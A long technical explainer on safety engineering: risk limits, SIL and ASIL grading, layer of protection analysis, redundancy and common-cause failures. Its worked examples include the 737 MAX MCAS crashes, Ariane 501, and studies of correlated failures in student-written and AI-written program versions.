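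The result depends heavily on the reaction time assumed for the model driver. At 1.5 seconds, the driver needs 59 m to stop and hits the pedestrian, who is 55 m away, so the automated car is allowed to hit her too. If the assumed reaction time were half a second shorter, the driver would stop in time and the automated car would have to avoid her. Publishing the model at least lets others see that choice and challenge it.

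A harder problem is that machines and people fail in different situations. An automated car never gets drunk, but it might miss a pedestrian in reflective clothing whom any careful driver would see. A lower overall crash rate would not make that failure acceptable to everyone. The draft partly addresses this by also requiring freedom from unreasonable risk, but does not specify how much risk is unreasonable.

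### The Boeing 737 MAX

In all these methods, a mistake at the start carries through to every later step. Boeing made such a mistake with one function of its 737 MAX airliner, and that function was implicated in two crashes that killed 346 people, as DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described the system in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle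 at which the air meets the wing, exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation during normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing chose this classification because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the changed flight path or the heavier controls, and correct it without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. FAA guidance at the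 time supported this reasoning, since it told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces.

Boeing had pilots respond to the failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with the other warnings the sensor would trigger on a real flight, when the control column would shake to warn of a stall and alerts would report disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes.

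Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but in March 2016 it decided to revise the system to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing did not change the hazard classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later said MCAS had developed from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, and asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing the consequences.

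The class determined what Boeing had to prove. The FAA's current guidance sets these requirements, and the rates were the same when Boeing did its assessment.

| Later check | Major failure condition | Catastrophic failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| May a single failure cause it? | Yes | No |
| Usual depth of analysis | Often a comparison with similar systems or a qualitative assessment | A detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |

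The lower hazard class permitted Boeing to let MCAS depend on one sensor. The NTSB explained that Boeing then had to show that every system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Boeing could pass each check with correct arithmetic and still have an aircraft that one faulty sensor could bring down. More careful calculation would not have exposed the problem, because the requirement itself was wrong.

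On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. Their captain switched off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and then left it off. They completed the flight by trimming manually.

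On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft read 59 degrees higher than the right. The flight data suggest this crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data also suggest the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

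The classification had in effect treated the pilots as a protective measure that never failed. Suppose a false activation happens once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure condition. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours, pilots could mishandle no more than one activation in 10,000. Two of the three crews in the NTSB's report lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but two losses among them are very hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 10,000.

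The official reviews criticised both the assumption and how the FAA had checked it. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots (reproduced in *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the review also found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work for the agency. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the review found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The FAA's own review of the aircraft (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue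 and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that as aircraft systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to cover every scenario, so complying with all of them does not guarantee safety. It recommended that designers remove hazards through the design itself and rely as little as possible on pilots to deal with them.

In 2020, Congress instructed the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on pilots must verify that they will get a warning and recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. It must also consider what happens if they react late or not at all, and it should not use pilots as a substitute for sound design. But the FAA still considers it unfeasible to quantify pilot error.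 Once a manufacturer has shown that a warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, its analysis may still assume that pilots respond correctly.

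## Dividing the target among several protective measures

A hazard assessment sets a limit on how often an accident may happen, such as one fatal collision in 100,000 years. Several measures usually protect against a hazard, and each removes part of the risk, so this limit cannot serve as the specification for a single brake or sensor. Engineers divide the limit among the hazards, and then among the measures against each hazard.

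IEC suggests dividing a limit on the risk to one person among hazards by giving each safety function a percentage of the total, based on experience with similar facilities. The British assumption that an airliner has 100 catastrophic failure conditions was a similar division. Suppose the owner of a building site accepts one death in 10,000 years from all its machinery and allots a tenth of that risk to a driverless vehicle running somebody over. The limit for this accident is then one death in 100,000 years.

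### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has two scales for the SIL of a safety function. One applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the other to functions that act more often or continuously. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a certification company's guide, gives these bands:

| SIL | Average PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
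|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A smoke alarm is rated by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). A fault in the alarm does no harm until there is a fire, so the rate of unprotected fires is the rate of fires multiplied by the PFD. But if the controller that keeps a drone level fails, the drone falls at once, so the hazard rate equals the controller's failure rate.

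The two scales match at about one demand a year. At that rate, a measure at the upper limit of SIL 1, with a PFD of 0.1, would fail to act 0.1 times a year. A measure at the same limit on the hourly scale, with 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, would fail about 0.09 times in the 8,760 hours of a year.

When demands are more frequent, the choice of scale can change the SIL. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, allows either scale for functions that act more than once a year. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, analysed a valve that must open when pressure builds up in a gas plant's flare system. The accident limit was one in 10,000 years, and a mechanical device backed up the valve. The valve system needed a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) at two demands a year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) at 20. On the hourly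 scale, the permitted failure rate does not depend on the number of demands. The paper's figures imply that the backup fails once in 100 demands, which would allow the valve system about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, or only SIL 1.

The hourly rate is more realistic at 20 demands a year, because the first demand after a fault reveals it and gives the plant a chance to repair the valve. Some product standards specify which scale to use. Intertek gives the example of ISO 13849, a machinery standard that requires the scale for frequent or continuous use.

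### Layer of protection analysis

Process plants often find the SIL by layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety and companies including Dow developed in the 1990s. IEC includes it among its example methods but does not prescribe any particular method. The analyst takes one accident and asks how often something happens that could start it, which is the initiating event. The analyst then lists the existing protective measures, called layers, and credits each with a PFD. The gap between the resulting accident rate and the limit is what a further measure has to close:

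required PFD = limit ÷ (rate of initiating events × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 …)

As an illustration, suppose the site vehicle would meet a person in its path 0.5 times a year, and each meeting would be fatal without protection. A barrier keeps people out, and a speed limiter slows the vehicle near the crossing so that they can step aside. Each fails one time in ten. The owner wants to add a function that stops the vehicle automatically. The last column shows the result if the limiter and the stop function share a position sensor, so that the limiter gets no separate credit.

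| Step | Limiter has its own sensor | Limiter shares the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PFD of the barrier | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PFD credited to the limiter | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Fatal meetings per year without the stop function | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Limit per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| PFD required of the stop function | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Grade | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

The owner should put the PFD in the purchase order as well as the SIL. A stop function with a PFD of 0.008 is also within the SIL 2 band, but it would allow four times as many deaths as the limit.

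A wrong position from the shared sensor could make the vehicle enter the crossing at full speed and also prevent it from stopping. If the limiter failed every time the stop function did, a stop function with a PFD of 0.002 would result in one death per 10,000 years, ten times the limit. Giving the limiter its own sensor may well be cheaper than building a SIL 3 stop function.

### What earns credit, and how much

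Before crediting a layer, the analyst checks that it is specific, independent, dependable and auditable. A specific layer prevents the accident being analysed. A wall around a petrol tank, for example, holds back spilt fuel but does not stop a vapour cloud from exploding. An independent layer still works when the initiating event has happened and the other layers have failed. A dependable layer works often enough to justify its PFD, and an auditable layer can be tested and has records to show it.

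*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), written by British regulators and fuel companies, similarly requires layers to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm alone is not a layer, because somebody still has to respond and close a valve. In the simplest form of the analysis, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. A more detailed form allows "sufficient" independence, but the analyst must then study how each part could fail.

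Credit also has upper limits. The group's guidance assumes that an ordinary control system, one not built to IEC 61511, has at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, even if the site's own records show fewer, partly because staff may change such a system without the checks that a safety system would get. A control system that also serves as a layer can be credited with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, a plant may claim one layer within the control system if that system is also the initiating cause, and two if it is not. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* gives a maximum factor of 100 for the two layers together.

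IEC sets the lowest target for any single electronic safety system at a PFD of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. It considers this the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Layers that each reduce risk only modestly also need upkeep. In the example, the barrier and the limiter together remove 99 percent of the risk, though neither may look like important safety equipment. Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* describes a new standard for such low-integrity layers, under which companies identify and test the functions they rely on, control changes to them and manage bypasses.

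### Several causes of one accident

An accident usually has more than one possible cause, and the limit covers all of them together. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, illustrated this with a petrol tank that overflows and produces an explosive cloud, an example based on the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. His figures are typical of analyses he had reviewed, though the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for which he worked, does not endorse them.

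In one of his five initiating events, staff connect the wrong tank once in 200 fillings. With 50 fillings a year, that makes 0.25 errors a year. The cloud forms only in calm weather, which has a probability of 0.03, and it ignites with a probability of 0.8. Three layers, each with a PFD of 0.1, stand in the way: an alarm with an operator's response, a check by a second operator, and an automatic shut-off. The result is six explosions per million years:

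0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The limit is one explosion in ten million years, so this cause alone requires an additional measure with a PFD of 0.017, or SIL 1. None of the five causes needs more than SIL 1 by itself, but together they would produce about 22 explosions per million years, which requires a PFD of 0.0046, or SIL 2. If a company designed only for the worst single cause, the explosion rate would be almost four times the limit.

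For a stuck level gauge, Chambers gave the alarm no credit, because it takes its reading from the same gauge.

### Credit for human response

HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. It accepts that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100. If the alarm runs through an ordinary control system, the fuel-storage guidance credits the alarm and the operator together with reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten. An operator who caused the problem by forgetting to stop filling the tank may get no credit for responding to the alarm.

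Adding a remote supervisor to the site vehicle could therefore relax the PFD required of the stop function from 0.002 to 0.02, which is SIL 1. This relies on a credit of ten for the supervisor, which would be hard to defend. If the vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s and a person steps out 10 m ahead, the supervisor has two seconds to notice, decide and stop it, over a radio link that adds its own delay.

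Aviation regulators let designers rely more on trained crews. EASA lets designers of high-risk drones assume in their calculations that the remote crew responds correctly, on terms similar to the FAA's for airliners. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, where the limits allowed pilots to mishandle only one activation in 10,000. HSE's typical figure of one in ten is 1,000 times higher. That may be too pessimistic for many failures, because airline pilots train for emergencies and usually fly in pairs. But an explicit figure would have shown how much the design depended on the pilots.

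### How carmakers grade a hazard

Carmakers using ISO 26262 grade a hazard by three factors instead of calculating a gap. Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries likely to be fatal. Exposure runs from E1 for very rare driving situations to E4 for those making up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 percent could.

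ISO gives the result in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same grades. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a motorway for no reason. A collision from behind could kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and many drivers behind could not avoid the car (C3). The total is 10, so the requirement to prevent false braking gets ASIL D. If the carmaker could show that 90 percent of the drivers behind would avoid a collision, controllability would improve to C2 and the grade would fall to ASIL C. For many other faults, the car's own driver is expected to keep control. The same fault may get a higher grade in a driverless car because nobody is there to do that.

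A carmaker may split an ASIL between independent elements. ISO calls this decomposition. For example, two separate computers might have to agree before the car brakes hard. The carmaker could then develop each to ASIL B instead of one to ASIL D. ISO marks this grade B(D) to show the original level. The split reduces the rigour required against systematic failures in each computer, but the target for random hardware failures still applies to the two together.

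### How aviation assigns development levels

For large aircraft, the DAL of a function depends on how severe its failure would be, not on how often the aircraft is in a dangerous situation. A function gets level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. For drones at SAIL V and VI, EASA assigns B to catastrophic, C to hazardous and D to major failure conditions.

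Aircraft makers can also use lower levels when an accident requires independent functions or items to fail together. The table compares what the rules allow for the most severe failures.

| | Starting level | Permitted with two independent elements |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ASIL D | B and B, C and A, or D and QM |
| Large aircraft | DAL A | B and B, or A and C |
| Drones at SAIL V and VI | DAL B | C and C |

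Two ASIL B elements are each two steps below the original ASIL D, while two DAL B elements are each only one step below the original DAL A. A carmaker may also combine an ASIL D element with one that has no safety grade, but in an aircraft, an element paired with a level A element must reach at least level C. These differences in how far each industry may lower the grades don't show which industry is safer.

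All these splits rest on the judgement that separately developed measures seldom share mistakes. Two teams using different tools could still make the same mistake if both received the same wrong requirement. The aviation guidelines therefore distinguish independence of functions, which guards against shared mistakes in requirements, from independence of items, which guards against shared mistakes in design and construction.

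### How credits get inflated

After the Buncefield explosion, HSE asked its laboratory to examine layer of protection analyses from fuel sites. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covered 15 of them and found that many did not show that their layers were independent. The same level sensor or controller often seemed to serve several layers. Analysts usually assigned operators' responses to alarms a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, which they copied from the standard without evidence from the site.

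Some analyses counted the same fact more than once. Analysts used the small number of people working at a depot to lower the probability that someone would be in the danger area, and then again to lower the probability of a death. One company multiplied its accident rate by 0.2 because its staff had training and by 0.5 because it had a fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues rejected both reductions, which together had cut the estimated risk to a tenth, though they thought some of the company's other figures were too cautious.

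Analysts can also easily count exposure twice. The tank in Chambers's example is being filled for 13.7 percent of the year, so an analyst can multiply the annual failure rate of its gauge by 0.137. Doing the same with the 0.25 connection errors a year would be wrong, because that figure already covers only fillings. It would understate the risk by a factor of about seven.

In cars, dividing driving situations too finely can lower the ASIL. Suppose motorway driving takes up 20 percent of driving time, which puts it in E4. An engineer could divide it by weather, light and traffic into ten situations of 2 percent each. Each would then be in E3, and false braking would drop from ASIL D to ASIL C in all ten, although the car would be no safer. With 40 situations of 0.5 percent each, it would drop to ASIL B. ISO forbids a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, but assessors have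 to decide what is inappropriate. Dividing situations this way is the same error as judging each cause of a tank explosion separately against a limit meant for all of them.

An estimate made in good faith can also go out of date. If the building site adds a night shift and the vehicle meets people twice as often, the stop function needs a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.002. The fuel-storage guidance warns that such changes can happen in normal operation without anyone realising that they affect the analysis.

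A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with less favourable figures, but only one of the 15 fuel-site analyses had done so. If the site vehicle's barrier and limiter each failed one time in five instead of one in ten, the stop function would need a PFD of 0.0005, and SIL 2 would no longer be enough.

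## Hardware failures, redundancy and shared causes

The owner of the building site needs the driverless vehicle's stop function to have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.002. A supplier has to show from the failure rates of the parts that its stop function meets this limit.

### Which failures count

Suppose the supplier's design has a single channel, consisting of a sensor, a small computer and a brake relay. The channel fails ten times per million hours. Five of these are what engineers call safe failures, which make the vehicle stop when it doesn't need to. The other five are dangerous, because the channel can no longer stop the vehicle. A self-test finds four of the dangerous failures within seconds. The fifth stays hidden until somebody tests the function or a person steps in front of the vehicle.

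Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the self-test finds, here 80 percent. Finding a failure doesn't help unless someone or something acts on it. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed failures at six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. Staff there usually repaired detected failures within days, but sometimes took several weeks. If the site vehicle kept running for three weeks after each detected failure, those failures alone would add 0.002 to the PFD and use up the owner's whole allowance. The calculations below assume that the vehicle halts as soon as the self-test finds a fault.

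### The PFD of one channel

That leaves one hidden dangerous failure per million hours. Call this rate λ and the time between full tests τ. Right after a test the channel works. The chance that it has since failed grows steadily, to λτ just before the next test, so on average it is half of that:

PFD = λτ ÷ 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044

With yearly testing, the channel's PFD is within the SIL 2 band but more than twice what the owner can accept. Testing every four months would lower the PFD to 0.0015.

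The formula assumes that the test reveals every hidden failure. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) uses the term proof test coverage for the share of hidden failures that a test reveals. If the yearly test reveals 90 percent of them, the rest accumulate for as long as the channel is in service. The average PFD over ten years is then 0.0083, almost double the value for a test that reveals them all.

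The failure rate is uncertain too. Suppose the supplier's figure comes from a single failure in a million hours of service. A true rate of 2.4 per million hours would produce more than one failure in that time with 70 percent probability, so statisticians call 2.4 the upper 70 percent confidence limit. At that rate the PFD is 0.011, which is only SIL 1. Ottermo and colleagues give such limits alongside their best estimates, and their data for equipment above the sea surface cover more than three billion operating hours. Makers of new kinds of robot rarely have that much data.

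For a measure in continuous use, the engineer compares the hourly rate of dangerous failures directly with the limit, without using the test interval.

### Adding a second channel

Suppose the supplier adds an identical channel, and either one can stop the vehicle. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.000019, which is slightly too low. If staff test both channels on the same day, both are most likely to be dead at the same time, shortly before the next test. The chance that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average over the year is:

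(λτ)² ÷ 3 = 0.00876² ÷ 3 = 0.000026

That is SIL 4, and about 170 times better than one channel. But it holds only if the channels fail independently.

Now suppose 5 percent of the hidden failures affect both channels at once, for instance because water gets into both housings. The second channel doesn't protect against these, so they contribute 5 percent of the single-channel figure, or 0.00022. The other 95 percent contribute 0.000023. The total is 0.00024, which meets SIL 3, and shared causes account for nine tenths of it.

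| Arrangement | PFD if channels are independent | PFD if 5 percent of failures strike all channels |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Two channels, either can stop the vehicle | 0.000026 | 0.00024 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.000077 | 0.00029 |
| Three channels, any one can stop the vehicle | 0.0000002 | 0.00022 |

A third channel therefore adds almost no protection, although requiring two of three to agree does prevent a single faulty channel from stopping the vehicle unnecessarily. Halving the shared fraction would help much more, reducing the two-channel figure to 0.00013. Without that change, the two-channel design easily meets the owner's limit of 0.002, but it would narrowly miss the limit of 0.0002 that the owner needs if the speed limiter shares the position sensor.

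### The beta factor

Engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause the beta factor, or β. Hauge and colleagues explain a common-cause failure as the combination of a root cause and a coupling factor that exposes several parts to that cause. For example, a calibration mistake is a root cause, and having the same technician calibrate every level sensor on a tank is the coupling factor. A company can train the technician to make the mistake rarer, or divide the sensors between two people so that one person's mistake affects fewer of them.

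Almost nobody has enough data to measure β for a new design. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, staff training and protection from heat and damp. The total score gives a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for logic units, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for the devices that carry out the action, such as valves or brakes. Hauge and colleagues found the scoring coarse. A designer can move two channels further apart and still get the same β.

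They also compared the β values used in the oil and gas industry, which came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear power stations, with operating experience. After reviewing some 12,000 maintenance notifications, they proposed values of 11 to 20 percent for equipment to which an earlier handbook had given 5 to 7 percent. With β at 15 percent, the PFD of the two-channel stop function rises from 0.00024 to 0.00068.

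The new values are also uncertain. For level sensors, the team had 54 hidden dangerous failures, 13 of which came from three shared events, including one that disabled nine sensors. Three accepted ways of estimating β from these records gave 13, 18 and 24 percent. Without the largest event, the method that gave 24 percent would have given 9 percent. The team also counted sensors that failed together in separate safety functions, which can overstate β for a redundant pair. Still, the evidence suggests that β is higher than designers have been assuming, and a supplier who claims 2 percent should have to justify that figure.

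### Rules that a low failure rate cannot override

Because these inputs are so uncertain, standards also limit what a designer may claim from the calculation. IEC requires a hardware design to meet the fault tolerance requirements in its tables as well as satisfy a reliability analysis. Fault tolerance is the number of faults the hardware can have and still do its job.

The tables also use the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. For the stop channel, it is nine out of ten, or 90 percent. The 2010 edition sets these maximum claims for complex parts such as microprocessors:

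| Safe failure fraction | One channel | Two channels, one is enough | Three channels, one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 percent | No claim | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60 to below 90 percent | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90 to below 99 percent | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99 percent or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The supplier could not claim more than SIL 2 for the single stop channel, however rarely it failed. This limit protects the public against a bad estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate were ten times the supplier's figure, the PFD would be 0.044 for one channel but only 0.0045 for two channels with a β of 5 percent.

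The safe failure fraction is a questionable measure because false alarms raise it. If the supplier reduces the number of times the channel halts the vehicle for no reason from five to two per million hours, the channel's safe failure fraction drops to six out of seven, or 86 percent. The maximum claim for one channel then falls to SIL 1, although the channel protects people exactly as well as before. IEC 61508 has an alternative route that relies on field data instead of the fraction, but this route still requires a second channel for SIL 3.

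ISO 26262 sets three hardware targets for cars. The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety requirement by themselves. The latent-fault metric is the share of these faults, again by failure rate, that do not stay hidden. The third target limits how often random hardware failures may violate the requirement.

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
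|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric, at least | 90 percent | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| Latent-fault metric, at least | 60 percent | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Violations per hour, below | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the electronics that control emergency braking fail 500 times per billion hours. Four of these failures would make the car brake falsely, with no safeguard to prevent it, so the first metric is 496 ÷ 500, or 99.2 percent. Another 60 disable a safeguard without anyone noticing, so the second is 436 ÷ 496, or 88 percent. The car would brake falsely about four times per billion hours, well below the limit of ten, but the design misses ASIL D because too many faults stay hidden. The carmaker has to add self-tests for the safeguards.

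### Checking a claim of independence

Some shared causes are parts that the designer can identify, and the calculation should include these separately instead of within β. Hauge and colleagues describe a fire during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered all of them, and air had probably remained in its lines after an overhaul.

A fault tree helps find parts that redundant channels share. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose each of the two stop channels has a 0.004 chance of being dead through its own faults, and both take power from one supply that has a 0.0004 chance of being dead. An analyst who counts the supply separately in each channel multiplies 0.0044 by 0.0044 and gets about 0.000019. In the tree, the same supply appears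 under both channels, so its failure alone is enough to disable both. The correct result is 0.0004 + 0.004², or about 0.00042, which is more than 20 times as high.

A fault tree contains only the connections the analyst thought of. Aircraft makers therefore also do a common-mode analysis, in which they check every AND in the tree for anything the joined events share, such as a supplier, a piece of software or a maintenance procedure. SAE's guideline ARP4761A, the companion to ARP4754B, adds two physical checks. In one, engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone, looking for supposedly separate parts that sit too close together. In the other, they take an outside event such as a fire or a burst tyre and trace everything it could damage. These three checks can disprove independence but can't prove it, because even a competent team can miss a link.

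### What the third edition of IEC 61508 changes

IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, which contains the hardware requirements, in May 2026. Voting closed on 13 November, but IEC's entry for the document shows no result yet. Voting on Part 5, which covers choosing a SIL, closed the same day. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition.

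Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures and on diagnostic functions. The draft guidance for Part 6 that IEC circulated in 2025 keeps the basic method of calculation and adds new ways of estimating β for circuit boards and complex chips, and a method for calculating failure rates from field data with confidence limits. It also shows how to include failures of the self-test in the PFD. If the self-test in the stop channel failed, all five dangerous failures per million hours would stay hidden instead of one, and the PFD with yearly testing would rise from 0.0044 to 0.022.

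### Ariane 501: two copies of one mistake

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was running as a backup. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two systems had identical hardware and software.

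The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included an alignment function that kept running for some time after lift-off, when Ariane 5 had no use for it. During the flight, this function produced a value too large to convert into the program's whole-number format. Engineers had found seven values that might cause such an error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, and left the other three unprotected because they believed those would stay within range. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the Board found no sign that anyone had checked the three values against that trajectory.

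The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so that the other could take over. That is sensible if the unit has a broken part, but the backup had already shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason, according to Linköping University's *Tema TTIT62*. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the nozzles swung to full deflection.

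β is 100 percent for a mistake like this, so a third or fourth copy would have failed too. The Board blamed a culture that addressed only random hardware failures, and noted that the shutdown had switched off two healthy units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

One remedy is to have separate teams each write a version of the software, then run all the versions together and take a majority vote. This is called N-version programming, and some of its supporters calculated its reliability as if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

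The researchers gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and was not allowed to discuss it with the others. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

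Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the mistakes were natural. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees.

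Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They said identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence in the published papers that their critics had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed with a method close to the critics' own, which also rejected independence.

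Knight and Leveson had a much stronger argument about independence. All these experiments used students, so it remained unclear whether professional teams would share fewer mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. In their data, a vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million cases from about 700 to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have reduced it to about one.

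*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 48 acceptable programs, written in three languages, failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even across languages and AI systems from different companies. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when all five came from the same model.

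A second version can also detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson gave the example of the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls disconnect if two separately written programs disagree for too long. The aircraft can land safely without these controls. However, the comparison can't detect an error if both programs make the same mistake.

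## Software: grading the development work instead of the failure rate

The relay in the site vehicle's stop function wears a little each time it switches, but the program that controls it does not wear. Given the same inputs and stored data, the program produces the same results, including any errors, for as long as it is in use.

A program can still have a failure rate, because the situations that trigger its mistakes arrive by chance. Knight and Leveson could measure such rates because they had a reference program to check the answers against, and because the failures they counted were far more common than an airliner can tolerate. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ellims (2015) recounted a discussion with the heads of an FAA certification panel. They did not believe that anyone could reliably calculate a failure rate for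 software, so the limit of one in a billion applied only to hardware. An analyst who leaves software out of a fault tree for this reason in effect gives it a failure rate of zero.

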